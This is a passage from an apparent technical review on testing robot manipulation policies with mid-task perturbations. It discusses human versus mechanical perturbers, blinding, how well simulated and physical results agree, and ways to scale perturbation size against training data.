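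The laboratory can also change. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, the policy failed in all eight trials from the same starting arrangements. If a laboratory tests one policy before such a change and another after it, researchers could mistake the effect of the change for a difference between the policies.

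A search of robotics preprints found no study that measured how much people differ when they perturb a robot arm mid-task. Huang and colleagues report that success rates differed by only about 2 to 3 percentage points between three operators. But the operators had also trained the policies, and the figure covers the whole final evaluation, so it doesn't isolate differences in how they perturbed the robot. Average success above 98% also left little room for a difference to appear.

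Medical researchers have compared manual and mechanical perturbations in studies of the pull test for Parkinson's disease, in which a clinician tugs a patient's shoulders backward and counts the steps the patient needs to recover. *Early Postural Instability in Parkinson's Disease* (Pérez-Sánchez and Grandas, 2019) used mechanical pulls because variable force may bias the test. In *Presence and origin of variability of the pull test and push-and-release test* (Jansen, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), three trained assessors each pulled 50 patients three times, and a treadmill also gave each patient five standardized jolts. A quarter of a second after a manual pull, the patient's breastbone had moved between 0.2 and 12.1 cm, compared with 1.8 to 4.1 cm after a jolt. The averages were almost the same, at 2.8 and 2.6 cm, so reporting only the averages would have hidden this difference in spread.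 The movement typically varied over a range of 1.9 cm across the three assessors' first pulls and 1.2 cm across repeated pulls by one assessor. Scores for the same patient differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 30% of patients with manual pulls and 18% with jolts. Part of this difference may come from the larger number of manual pulls. The variation that remained with the treadmill presumably came mostly from the patients, just as a robot policy can succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions.

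These distances can't be applied to people moving blocks, but a similar experiment with a robot would be simple. The arm could replay one recorded movement without a policy, while several people each try to move a block 10 cm on cue and a camera records the result. Because the arm would not react to the block, nearly all the variation would come from the people. Repeating the test with a policy in control would then show how much this variation affects success.

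### Machines that apply the change

Laboratories that test walking robots have gone further in replacing human perturbers with machines. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) criticized the usual pushes, kicks and pokes with hockey sticks as hard to repeat. They used an air-powered ram from car-safety and helmet research to hit a humanoid robot as it stepped in place. The ram's top speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the speed predicted from its air pressure, over a range of 1.5 to 4.4 m/s.

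*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes a cheaper device, in which a weight on a rope pulls a standing robot with a set force for a set time, without human input. The impulse is the force multiplied by its duration, and the experimenter can vary force and duration separately to find out when the robot falls.

The ram makes the blow consistent, but the robot's state at impact still varies. Either foot may be in the air, and the body may be swaying toward the ram or away from it. Weng and colleagues argue that testing every robot at one fixed point in its step would be unfair, because this variation is part of how the robot walks. For robot arms, the CALVIN-MAX results on sensor noise suggest that the stage of the task can matter too much to leave the timing to chance.

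Weng and colleagues also found that a harder impact didn't always lead to a worse outcome. Testing at a single strength can therefore be misleading, even if a machine repeats it very precisely, so a test should include several strengths.

On a tabletop, a second robot arm could push the block along a programmed path. This would fix the intended distance, direction and speed, although the block could still turn or slip. The second arm would also appear in the camera images, and the policy's training data may not include one. A moving surface under the block, like the conveyor belt in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, avoids this problem but limits the directions in which the block can move.

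The tested robot's own control software can also apply the perturbation. It can shift the arm by, say, 5 cm partway through a movement, or open the gripper so that it drops an object, as in the physical trials of *ReViP*. This is repeatable and needs no extra equipment, and nobody has to reach into the scene. But it doesn't test how the robot responds to an outside force, because the robot's own motors move the arm and there is no push for the arm to resist or for its force sensors to detect.

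A commanded shift of 5 cm can also affect two policies differently. If a policy's queued actions specify absolute positions, the next action sends the arm back toward its original path. If they specify movements relative to the current position, the arm stays off course until the policy corrects it. A report should therefore state which kind of action the policy uses, whether the shift is commanded or a person pushes the arm.

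### Making hand perturbations more consistent

A laboratory without such a machine can use a computer to signal when a person should apply the perturbation. If the block starts at a known position, the computer can use the robot's joint sensors to calculate the distance from the gripper to the block and sound a tone at the trigger. Once the robot has touched the block, the computer also needs a camera or tracker to locate the block. The person no longer has to judge when to act, but their reaction time still varies. If the signal starts a machine instead, the delay can be short and nearly constant.

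Marks on the table can fix the start and end positions of a movement, and therefore its distance and direction, but not its speed or path. If the robot has already nudged the block, moving it to a fixed mark gives a different displacement than planned. Marks that the cameras can see should also be present in the undisturbed trials, in case they affect the policy.

Yakefu and colleagues avoid marks by overlaying a reference image on the live camera image. The tester adjusts the objects until the two match. They report that this gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers, but they used it only before the robot started. A person doesn't have time to match an image while the gripper is approaching the block.

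Motion tracking shows what human perturbers did, though it doesn't make them more consistent. A camera or a tracker on the object can record when it moved, how far, how fast and in which direction. For the medical pull test, *Precision Balance Assessment in Parkinson's Disease* (Ellrich et al., 2024) found that a single depth camera measured the strength of the pull accurately compared with a full motion-capture system. In robot tests, the perturber's hand may hide the block from the camera, so the camera's position matters.

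The measurement also has to end before the gripper touches the block, because after that the block's movement reflects both the perturbation and the robot's response. Jansen and colleagues had the same problem when patients began to recover their balance, so they measured soon after the pull.

With tracking, a laboratory can repeat trials in which the perturbation was too large, too small or too late. It should set the tolerance in advance and apply it without knowing whether the robot succeeded. Otherwise, the experimenter might look for a reason to repeat failures but accept successes after equally poor perturbations.

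### Blinding and random order

None of these measures stops a person from treating one policy more gently than another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating policies within a session without telling the evaluator which one is running. Yakefu and colleagues propose a similar procedure for comparisons, in which the tester sets out the objects before the computer chooses a policy at random. They had not yet started using it when they described it.

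Running the trials in random order also protects against drift, because a perturber's tiredness or a change in the light then affects all policies to a similar extent. It doesn't make individual perturbations more alike.

Blinding is harder when the perturbation comes mid-task, because the perturber sees the robot move first and may recognize a policy by its jerky movements or its pauses between action chunks. A laboratory can reduce the resulting bias by drawing the distance, direction and trigger at random before each run, so that the perturber has fewer decisions to make. It can also ask the perturber to guess the policy after each run. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

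Someone other than the perturber should judge success, ideally from a video that doesn't identify the policy. This is useful even when a laboratory tests only one policy, with and without a perturbation, because a judge who sees only the final scene, unlike the perturber, may not know which trials were perturbed.

### When a free hand is useful

Perturbing a robot freely by hand needs no special equipment and works with almost any object or task. A person can try many kinds of change in an hour, including ones that nobody thought to put in a script. These advantages make it a good way to look for weaknesses before designing a controlled test.

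Variation between hand movements can be useful. Twenty pushes by a person cover a range of distances and directions, while a machine might repeat one movement that the policy happens to handle unusually well. But if the laboratory doesn't record the movements, it can't tell which ones caused the failures.

Hand perturbations are also closer to what robots will face around people. Someone who moves a cup in a kitchen may block the camera, cast a shadow or bump into something else. Many simulated tests instead move the object instantly to a new place. Weng and colleagues similarly criticize simulated pushes on walking robots because the force often keeps the same direction even when the robot's body turns.

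This realism makes failures harder to interpret. The robot may fail because the block has moved or because a hand appeared in its camera image. A physical version of the null control would help separate these causes. In some trials, the person would reach in at the usual moment, touch the block and withdraw without moving it. If the robot fails more often in these trials than when left alone, the hand itself is causing some of the failures.

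When policies are compared, random variation in a person's movements is less serious than bias. It makes the results noisier, but with blinding and random order it doesn't systematically favour one policy. Twenty trials per condition are often too few to detect anything but a large difference. Adding trials reduces the noise, but not the bias of a perturber who is gentler with a favourite policy. A laboratory with a small budget should therefore start with blinding and random order, then add a cue, marked positions and a camera. A machine is most worthwhile when the test depends on exact force or timing.

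## Whether simulated and physical perturbations test the same thing

A policy that loses 20 percentage points when a simulated block moves won't necessarily lose the same amount when somebody moves a real one.

### What a simulator offers and what it leaves out

Simulation is attractive mainly because it allows many more trials. *RoboDojo* reports that 180 physical trials of the policy π0.5 took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per trial including the reset. At that rate, the 16,000 runs per policy that Zhang and colleagues used in LIBERO-MAX would take about 300 continuous hours, even if the perturbations added no time.

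A simulator can also trigger perturbations exactly and replay them, although results can vary slightly between computers. In RoboDojo, three policies were each run on three graphics cards of the same model, and overall success rates had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points between cards. This variation is too small to matter for most perturbation effects.

The most obvious difference is that many simulated tests move a block instantly, whereas a block pushed by hand may turn, tip or hit its neighbours on the way, with the hand in view. An instant move could be harder for a policy to handle because it comes without warning, or easier because nothing hides the block and the program has checked that it lands somewhere suitable.

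*Spatial Attention* (2026), a study of how long a policy should act before looking again, moves objects in both simulated and physical tests. The simulator moves the target sideways once the gripper is close. In the physical tests, a camera slider (a rail for smooth camera shots) carries a cube sideways in one of five directions. The slider is a useful way to move an object without a human hand, but the study uses it to compare control methods, not to compare the simulator with the robot.

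Contact is another weak point of simulation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), the policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes and 3 of 9 physical ones. The team attributes the difference largely to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. If a wrong weight can matter this much in an undisturbed task, it could matter even more when the perturbation is a push. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies for a multi-fingered hand all did well in simulation but varied widely on the robot. Those with more stable contact had a smaller gap between simulated and physical performance.

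Simulators can also pause while a policy computes its next actions, but the physical world keeps moving. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark in which objects keep moving during the computation. Its policy takes 0.226 seconds to compute each action chunk, and an object moving at 0.5 m/s travels 11 cm in that time. To handle the delay, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot moves and discards outdated actions. Without these two features, its success rate fell from 47.1% to 30.3%. A simulator that paused would have hidden most of this problem. The delay probably matters less after a single abrupt move, because the block stays where it lands.

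Some perturbations avoid these difficulties because they exist only in software. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) halved the brightness values of the camera images both in simulation and on the robot. The perturbation is therefore identical in both, but it doesn't fully reproduce a dark room, where shadows and camera noise also change.

### Related disturbances in both settings

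Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, tested several related mid-task disturbances in simulation and on a physical robot. Their method, CoRe, detects when a policy has gone off course and moves the arm and any relevant objects to a state from which the policy can continue. The relevant results here are from their tests of the policies without CoRe.

The simulated tests use a Franka Panda arm and ten long LIBERO tasks, with one of four physical disturbances per run:

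- In an arm collision, a random torque acts on all seven joints for five steps.
- In a grasp failure, the program opens the gripper while it is carrying an object.
- In an object displacement, the target jumps 12 cm in a random direction before the robot reaches it.
- In an object tip, a brief twisting force topples the target.

Only the displacement changes position instantly. The collision and the tip apply forces, and the simulator computes the result, though the program rejects collisions that push any object more than 15 cm.

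Each disturbance occurs after 30%, 55% or 75% of the relevant phase. The phase is the whole task for a collision, the time before contact for a moved or tipped object, and the time spent carrying for a grasp failure. The team measured these phases in each policy's undisturbed runs. If the gripper comes within 6 cm of the target before the scheduled time, the program moves or tips the target immediately.

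The physical trials used an xArm6 and a version of π0.5 trained on 300 remote-controlled demonstrations of picking, placing and pushing. The fractions were again 0.30, 0.55 and 0.75, but the completion time was measured on this robot as the earliest step at which the undisturbed policy had finished the skill.

The control software creates each physical "collision" by turning the arm's joints by random amounts, without anything hitting the arm. It draws these amounts from a range of about 7 to 18 degrees, then reduces them for the base and two wrist joints. It rejects any movement that would bring the gripper within 10 cm of the table or near the edge of the workspace, or bring a joint to its limit. The software saves each movement and repeats it in a paired trial, so the policy is tested with the same command with and without CoRe.

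In the other physical disturbance, a scene rearrangement, the controller freezes the arm and prompts an operator to move all three objects on the table. It then observes the new scene and returns control to the policy. This removes the operator's reaction time and keeps hands away from a moving arm. But the robot never acts while the objects are moving, so for the policy the change is closer to a simulated jump than to a push during a reach. The paper doesn't report how far the operator moved the objects.

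In three further conditions, a new instruction replaced the original partway through the trial. Each of the five conditions had 20 trials with CoRe and 20 without, paired by starting layout and run back to back. The table shows how often π0.5 succeeded without CoRe.

| Disturbance | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Arm collision | 37.0% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Target displaced (simulation) or all objects rearranged (robot) | 43.8% | 4 of 20 (20%) |
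| Grasp failure | 65.0% | Not tested |
| Object tip | 28.0% | Not tested |
| New instruction: pick up another object | 29.0% | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| New instruction: push instead of pick | 33.0% | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| New instruction: push instead of place | 85.0% | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The robot, tasks, training data and disturbances all differ between the columns, so the first two rows are weak evidence that simulation gets collisions about right and makes moved objects look too easy. For example, the simulator moves one object and the operator moves three, which the team meant to be harder. The results are also imprecise, since 9 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 66%.

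Readers also can't compare how much the disturbances reduced success in simulation and on the physical robot. The physical policy succeeded in 58 of 60 undisturbed trials, but the tables for the simulated LIBERO tasks list only success after a disturbance. The effect of timing can't be compared either, because the paper doesn't break down its physical results without CoRe by depth. In simulation, π0.5's success with a displaced target fell from 51.0% at the earliest depth to 37.0% at the latest.

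The instruction changes are more revealing because their simulated and physical versions both use an xArm6, and a new instruction involves no force, hand or moving object that could be simulated inaccurately. Yet when told to push instead of place, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of simulated runs and 5% of physical trials. The cause must be other differences, such as the objects, the exact tasks or the training, which included 5,000 scripted demonstrations in simulation. Matching the perturbation is therefore not enough to make the results comparable.

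The physical robot can also fail in ways that may not stop a simulated one. Of the 100 disturbed trials without CoRe, 21 ended in a collision or an emergency stop. A simulated arm that hits the table may still complete the task.

Other teams that work in both settings have not counted physical recoveries. *ARSTAG* (2026) measured recovery from failed grasps in simulation, but for the robot it only shows examples, such as an operator moving a cone before the gripper touches it. Xie and colleagues ran 960 physical trials per method, using a second arm to set objects in motion along fixed paths. They tested disturbances only in simulation because they couldn't reliably reproduce the disturbances' strength and contact conditions for each method on the robot.

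### Agreement when nothing changes mid-task

Many more studies compare simulated and physical success without a mid-task change, and they usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation, *r*, is 1 if the simulated and physical rates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the policies and is 1 if that order is the same in both settings. Both can be 1 even when the simulated and physical rates differ, as they are for three policies that succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs and 40%, 30% and 20% of physical trials.

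Simulated and physical results can agree very well on simple, undisturbed tasks. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 physical attempts. The follow-up *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 in cluttered scenes, and the five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in physical tests.

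Simulated and physical results agree less well on precise tasks. For one policy in *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and physical progress scores was 0.99 on general tasks and 0.84 once three precision tasks were included. Behaviour can also differ when success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated runs and 100% of physical trials, but the physical robot did it smoothly on the first try while the simulated one needed repeated attempts. A perturbation triggered late in the task could therefore occur when the two robots are in quite different situations.

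The size and direction of the error also vary. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. When the same episode ended differently in the two settings, the simulated robot succeeded 57 times and the physical robot 10 times. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs physical scenes in a simulator, simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case, although the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99. A constant error would cancel out when a laboratory subtracts perturbed from undisturbed success, but nobody has shown that the error stays constant when something changes mid-task.

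RoboDojo has 42 simulated and 18 physical tasks, which by design are not matched one to one, and it describes the two rankings as "only partially aligned". π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of simulated runs and 12.8% of physical trials. Across the ten policies with results in both settings, the published success rates have a Spearman correlation of about 0.63. Most of the disagreement comes from InternVLA-A1, which ranks eighth in simulation and second on the physical robots. Without this policy, the correlation is about 0.85. All 13 of its physical successes came from three of the 18 tasks. The choice of tasks could explain this mismatch as easily as the simulator could.

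Static shifts are a closer comparison, because they test whether simulation also reveals the right weaknesses. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran five policies on nine matched tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical rollouts. It changed the images, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled. The average Spearman correlation was 0.70 for the simulator REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, a well-known attempt to recreate physical test scenes in simulation. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports that SIMPLER doesn't correlate strongly with physical results for recent general-purpose policies.

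These averages are rough because the researchers ran only five physical rollouts per policy, task and kind of change, and a random order of five policies would score 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. SIMPLER also had no test with new objects. The pattern of weaknesses is as informative as the ranking. On the physical robot, new objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM showed the same pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance far more than new objects did, so a laboratory that relied on it could spend its time fixing the wrong weakness.

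*MANIGUARD* (2026) comes closer to comparing losses. It tested three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with and without a static change to the target or its location, and ran 30 rollouts per combination in each setting. Simulated and physical task success had a correlation of 0.91, and the policies ranked the same in both settings. The change also affected success in the same direction in all cases but one, where the physical success rate was already near zero. But it found that simulation did not predict the actual level of safety.

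None of these comparisons includes a mid-task change, and a search of robotics preprints found no other that does. Good agreement under static shifts is encouraging, but it may not carry over to mid-task changes. Static shifts don't involve outdated actions, moving objects or hands in the image, all of which simulators handle differently from a laboratory. Even within one simulator, the tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave very different results for a camera change made before the task and one made during it.

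### Replaying a physical perturbation in simulation

A direct test would record what happened to the physical robot and do the same thing to a simulated one. It would need several policies and a simulated copy of the scene, with measured weights, friction and camera positions. The trained versions, action rates and time limits would have to be the same in both settings. The experiment could then run as follows:

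1. Each policy attempts the task undisturbed in both settings, from the same starting layouts.
2. On the physical robot, a machine moves the block during the reach. The laboratory records the block's path, the arm's joint positions, the images and actions, and the time the policy takes to compute.
3. The simulator moves the arm through the recorded joint positions up to the start of the perturbation. The policy then takes over with the same queued actions and memory, while the block follows its recorded path.
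4. The simulator repeats the run, but the block jumps straight to its final position.

Starting from the recorded joint positions ensures both robots approach the block the same way. The recorded path is only valid until the gripper touches the block, after which the simulator has to calculate the contact. The simulator should also let time pass while the policy computes.

Comparing the third and fourth steps would show how much it matters that simulated objects jump. In further runs, the laboratory could add a rendered hand or remove the computing delay to test each omission separately. The physical trials would also need null controls, in which the machine approaches without moving the block.

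The comparison should cover losses as well as rankings, as these invented results show:

| | Simulation: undisturbed → perturbed | Loss | Robot: undisturbed → perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% → 70% | 20 points | 60% → 20% | 40 points |
| Policy B | 80% → 50% | 30 points | 50% → 15% | 35 points |

Policy A does better than policy B in every condition, so the simulated and physical tests rank them the same way. But the perturbation reduces B's performance more in simulation and A's more on the robot.

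Yang and colleagues also propose measuring how far simulated and physical trajectories diverge, though they report no results. Comparing the movements after a perturbation in this way could show whether the simulated and physical robots fail in the same way. Even if their success rates match, one might keep reaching for the block's old position while the other finds the block but fumbles the grasp.

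The arm collisions from the CoRe study would be easier to start with. Zhang, Liu and colleagues have already recorded the joint movements they commanded on the physical xArm6, and they have a simulated xArm6 from their instruction tests. They would still need to recreate the physical objects and run the same trained policy, but they wouldn't need a simulated hand or a machine to push anything.

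## Measuring the size of a perturbation against the training data

Moving a block 6 cm can be a harder test for one policy than for another, depending on how much the block's position varied in each policy's training data. Suppose its position along the table had a standard deviation of 3 cm in policy A's demonstrations and 10 cm in policy B's. If the block starts at the average position, the move takes it 6 / 3 = 2 standard deviations away for policy A and 6 / 10 = 0.6 for policy B. If the positions follow a bell curve, the block was at least that far from the average in about 5% of policy A's demonstrations and 55% of policy B's.

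### Size and unfamiliarity

A longer move can also leave the block in a more familiar position than a shorter one would. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 cm and the block starts 6 cm to the right of the average position. Moving it 12 cm to the left puts it 6 cm to the left of the average, where it is no more unusual than before. Moving it only 6 cm to the right puts it 12 cm, or two standard deviations, from the average.

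A report therefore needs two numbers. Let *x* be the old position, *x′* the new one, and *μ* and *σ* the average and standard deviation in the training data:

- The size of the change is the distance from *x* to *x′*, divided by *σ*. It is 2 for the move to the left and 1 for the move to the right.
- The unfamiliarity of the result is the distance from *μ* to *x′*, divided by *σ*. It is 1 for the move to the left and 2 for the move to the right.

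In a static shift, only the unfamiliarity of the block's new position can affect the policy, because the policy never saw the old position in that trial. In a mid-task perturbation, the size of the move also matters, because the farther the block moves, the more widely the queued actions miss it.

Even the undisturbed scene can differ from the training data. The policies in CALVIN-MAX trained in three scenes, and Pakdamansavoji tested them in a fourth. A new table color could make the fourth scene more or less like the training scenes.

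### Four scales for one position

An invented example shows how much the choice of scale matters. In half of a policy's demonstrations, the block is within 5 cm of a mark on the table, and in the other half it is within 5 cm of a second mark 20 cm to the right. The positions are spread evenly around each mark, so their average is halfway between the marks and their standard deviation is 10.4 cm. In the test, the block starts on the left mark, and an experimenter moves it 6, 10 or 20 cm to the right.

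| Scale | Formula | 6 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | *d*, from *x* to *x′* | 6 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Fraction of the training range | *d* / (*x*max − *x*min) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Standardized distance from the average | (*x′* − *μ*) / *σ*, ignoring the sign | 0.38 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Distance to the nearest demonstration | Smallest distance from *x′* to any training position *xᵢ* | 1 cm | 5 cm | About 0 |

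The 20 cm move is the largest in raw units, but it puts the block where half of the demonstrations had it. The 10 cm move puts the block in a gap that no demonstration covers, yet its standardized distance is zero. This measure makes the least familiar position look the most ordinary because a standard deviation describes a single cluster well but not the two clusters in these demonstrations.

Raw distance belongs in every report, because another laboratory needs it to repeat the test. But it can't combine different kinds of change, because there is no general rule for converting degrees of rotation into centimetres of movement.

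The fraction of the range depends on the two most extreme demonstrations. If one stray demonstration had the block 60 cm to the right of the left mark, the 6 cm move would go from 0.20 of the range to 0.09, although the policy would have learned almost nothing new. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is more stable. Neither measure shows whether the block ends up inside the range.

The distance to the nearest demonstration can identify a gap in the training data, but one stray demonstration can make a sparsely covered area look well covered. The distance also tends to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, even if they cover the same area. Averaging the distances to, say, the ten nearest demonstrations makes the measure less sensitive to a stray one.

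A density estimate uses all the demonstrations. It places a small bell curve of width *h* on each training position and adds up their heights at *x′*:

*p*(*x′*) = (1 / *nh*) Σ *K*((*x′* − *xᵢ*) / *h*)

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *K* is the bell curve. A low density means an unfamiliar position. The result depends on the width *h*. A very small width leaves gaps between neighbouring demonstrations, while a width of 10 cm would fill the gap between the two marks.

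### Positions that depend on each other

In demonstrations, the gripper is usually close to the block late in a reach, so their positions are strongly correlated. Let *a* be the gripper's sideways position and *b* the block's, each in standard deviations from its average, and suppose their correlation *ρ* is 0.9.

In the state (1, 1), the gripper and the block are both one standard deviation to the right of their means. In the state (1, −1), the gripper is one standard deviation to the right and the block is one to the left. Each coordinate is equally far from its mean in both states, so a measure that ignores the correlation gives both states the same distance, √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

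The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes the correlation into account. Its general formula is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the list of coordinates, *μ* the list of their averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For two coordinates with unit variance, it becomes

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

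- For (1, 1), *D*² = (1 − 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 1.05, so *D* = 1.03.
- For (1, −1), *D*² = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20, so *D* = 4.47.

If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 59% of them lie farther out than (1, 1), but fewer than 1 in 20,000 lie farther out than (1, −1).

A mid-task perturbation can produce this kind of state. If the standard deviation of the block's position is 3 cm, moving the block 6 cm to the left during the reach changes the state from (1, 1) to (1, −1). Moving it to the same place before the task begins may produce a familiar state, because the arm is still in its usual starting pose and many demonstrations may have begun with the block there.

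An unfamiliar combination doesn't necessarily cause a failure. Pakdamansavoji found no detectable timing effect for physical changes in CALVIN-MAX. Either the policies handled the new combinations, or those combinations were less unusual than the one in this example.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness as the standardized distance when the data form several clusters. It also grows with the number of coordinates. Only 0.3% of normally distributed data lie beyond a distance of 3 with one coordinate, but more than half do with ten. Reporting the share of training states that lie farther out than the perturbed state avoids this problem.

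The measured size also depends on which training states are used for comparison. A block 5 cm above the table is ordinary while the robot carries it but very unusual before the grasp. Comparing the perturbed state only with training states from the same stage of the task keeps these two cases separate.

### Features, pixels and success rates

Object positions are often missing from physical demonstrations, which may contain only images, robot states and actions. A measure based on the policy's own features doesn't need them. The recovery method CoRe has a detector of this kind, which works as follows:

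1. Each time the policy predicts actions, the program reads the numbers in the last layer of the network's action module before they become movements. It averages them over several random passes.
2. It standardizes each number and calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the average for that task.
3. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold for several predictions in a row.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculate the averages and the covariance from rollouts in normal conditions and set the threshold using successful rollouts, not the training data. The score therefore measures how far the policy is from its usual behaviour. If the demonstrations contain two routes to a block and the policy normally takes one, the other could get a high score even though the policy was trained on it.

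Scores from two policies aren't comparable either, because each network has its own features. A network's features may also barely respond to something important, such as an obstacle, so the score can stay low while the arm moves straight toward it.

For camera changes, the displacement of the image in pixels is more informative than the angle. CALVIN's fixed camera is about 4 m from the table and has a 10° field of view. Pakdamansavoji chose the milder camera shift to move the image by 10 to 20 pixels, which took a turn of 0.7° sideways and 0.35° vertically. At the same image resolution, a camera with a 60° field of view would have to turn about six times as far to move the image by the same amount.

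Pixel displacement doesn't show how much the camera position varied in training. It also depends on the image resolution and each object's distance from the camera, and it can't measure a change in lighting because the objects stay in the same place.

Another option is to measure size by how often a set of reference policies fails, as RoboRecover's filter does. Such a scale can't explain why a change is difficult, because it defines a severe change as one that makes policies fail. The scale also depends on which reference policies are used.

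### Offsets without a common scale

*ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested household skills such as pouring and closing doors from restored simulator states. The robot's starting state was shifted before the policy acted, so these are static shifts, but the offsets are unusually well documented. In one condition, the robot's base moved by 8.0 to 11.8 cm, with a median of 9.9 cm. In another, the arm or torso joints changed, and the median change in the joint that moved most was 0.916 radians, or about 52°.

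On the full benchmark, the policy StarVLA-PI succeeded in 60.1% of trials from the demonstrated starts, 51.2% with the base moved and 26.5% with the joints changed. StarVLA-GR00T's results were similar, at 63.5%, 51.3% and 28.2%. Whether a 52° change in the joints is larger than a 10 cm move of the base depends on how much each varied in the demonstrations, so we can't conclude from these success rates alone that the policies are more sensitive to their joints than to the position of their base.

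A smaller version of the benchmark also included π0.5. Changing the joint positions lowered its success by 27 points, from 80.0% to 53.0%, while three other policies lost 43 to 49 points. One possible reason for the smaller drop is that π0.5 had seen more varied arm poses in its earlier training. Wei and colleagues also gave the policies different kinds of action. π0.5 outputs absolute joint positions, which can pull the arm back toward familiar poses. The StarVLA policies output movements relative to the current pose, so the arm can stay off course. The same offset in radians may therefore be easier for π0.5 to correct.

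The random errors in RoboRecover are harder to convert into a physical size. During the first 150 steps, Li and colleagues add a random number between −1 and 1 to each of the three translation coordinates of the robot's action. These numbers are in normalized units, so converting them to centimeters requires the scaling factor. If the normalized actions also run from −1 to 1, as is common, an error can be as large as the largest possible command.

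Even with the scaling factor, the size of the error at each step doesn't show how far the robot deviates overall. The errors are independent, so they partly cancel. If the policy made no corrections and every error took effect, the typical deviation in one direction after 150 steps would be √(150 / 3), or about 7 units. A constant error of 1 unit per step would add up to 150 units. In practice, the policy makes corrections, and the simulator uses the original action whenever the arm can't carry out the altered one. A report on this kind of perturbation should therefore also state how far the robot was from its undisturbed path when the errors stopped.

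### The same change at several strengths

The cleanest way to study the effect of size is to keep the cases fixed and vary only the strength. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues repeated the camera test on X-VLA with each case's change in camera position, angle and field of view multiplied by 0.25 or 0.5. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of the 1,000 cases with the original view.

| Strength | Success, shifted from the start | Success, shifted mid-task | Early-shift runs that failed without coming within 18 cm of the object |
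|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 119 |
| 50% | 7.0% | 29.1% | 305 |
| 100% | 1.3% | 12.4% | 516 |

The damage isn't proportional to the strength of the shift. At half strength, the shift caused 91% of the loss seen at full strength when it was in place from the start, and 70% when it was introduced mid-task.

The type of failure also changes with the strength of the shift. With the mildest early shift, X-VLA usually reached the object and failed afterwards. At full strength, it more often failed to get near the object. A developer who saw only the full-strength result might work on the approach and miss X-VLA's problems near the object under milder shifts.

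Pakdamansavoji tested five perturbation strengths in CALVIN-MAX, with 60 cases per strength for each of three policies. For sensor noise, the strength multiplier scaled both the noise and the share of the image that the program blocked out. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the perturbation was present from the start of the instruction.

| Change and policy | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
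|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, FLOWER | +2 | −2 | −5 | −15 | −52 |
| Sensor noise, MoDE | −2 | −7 | −13 | −18 | −45 |
| Sensor noise, X-VLA | −2 | −7 | −10 | −40 | −62 |
| Camera shift, FLOWER | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Camera shift, MoDE | +3 | 0 | +3 | +2 | −5 |
| Camera shift, X-VLA | 0 | −10 | −27 | −55 | −63 |

At the default noise level, the three policies differ by only a handful of cases. At twice that level, X-VLA loses more than twice as much as the others. A test at only one level could have supported either conclusion, depending on the level. A larger change also isn't always harder to handle, since a camera shift four times the default barely affected FLOWER.

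The effect of timing on X-VLA under sensor noise was largest at a middle strength, as it was with the camera shift in LIBERO-MAX. When the noise began mid-task instead of at the start of the instruction, X-VLA gained 2 points at the default noise level, 16 at twice that level and 6 at four times. This makes sense because a weak change does little harm even when it starts early, while a very strong one can make a policy fail even if it has already made progress.

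All ten policies were tested with the strongest noise, which affected only the fixed camera. In realized cases, UniVLA lost 81 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 79 when the noise was present from the start, while GR-1 lost 9. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT receive images only from the fixed camera, but GR-1 also has a camera on the gripper. The same noise therefore corrupted all of the visual input for some policies and only part of it for others. This difference doesn't fully explain the losses, because X-VLA also has a gripper camera and lost 73 points.

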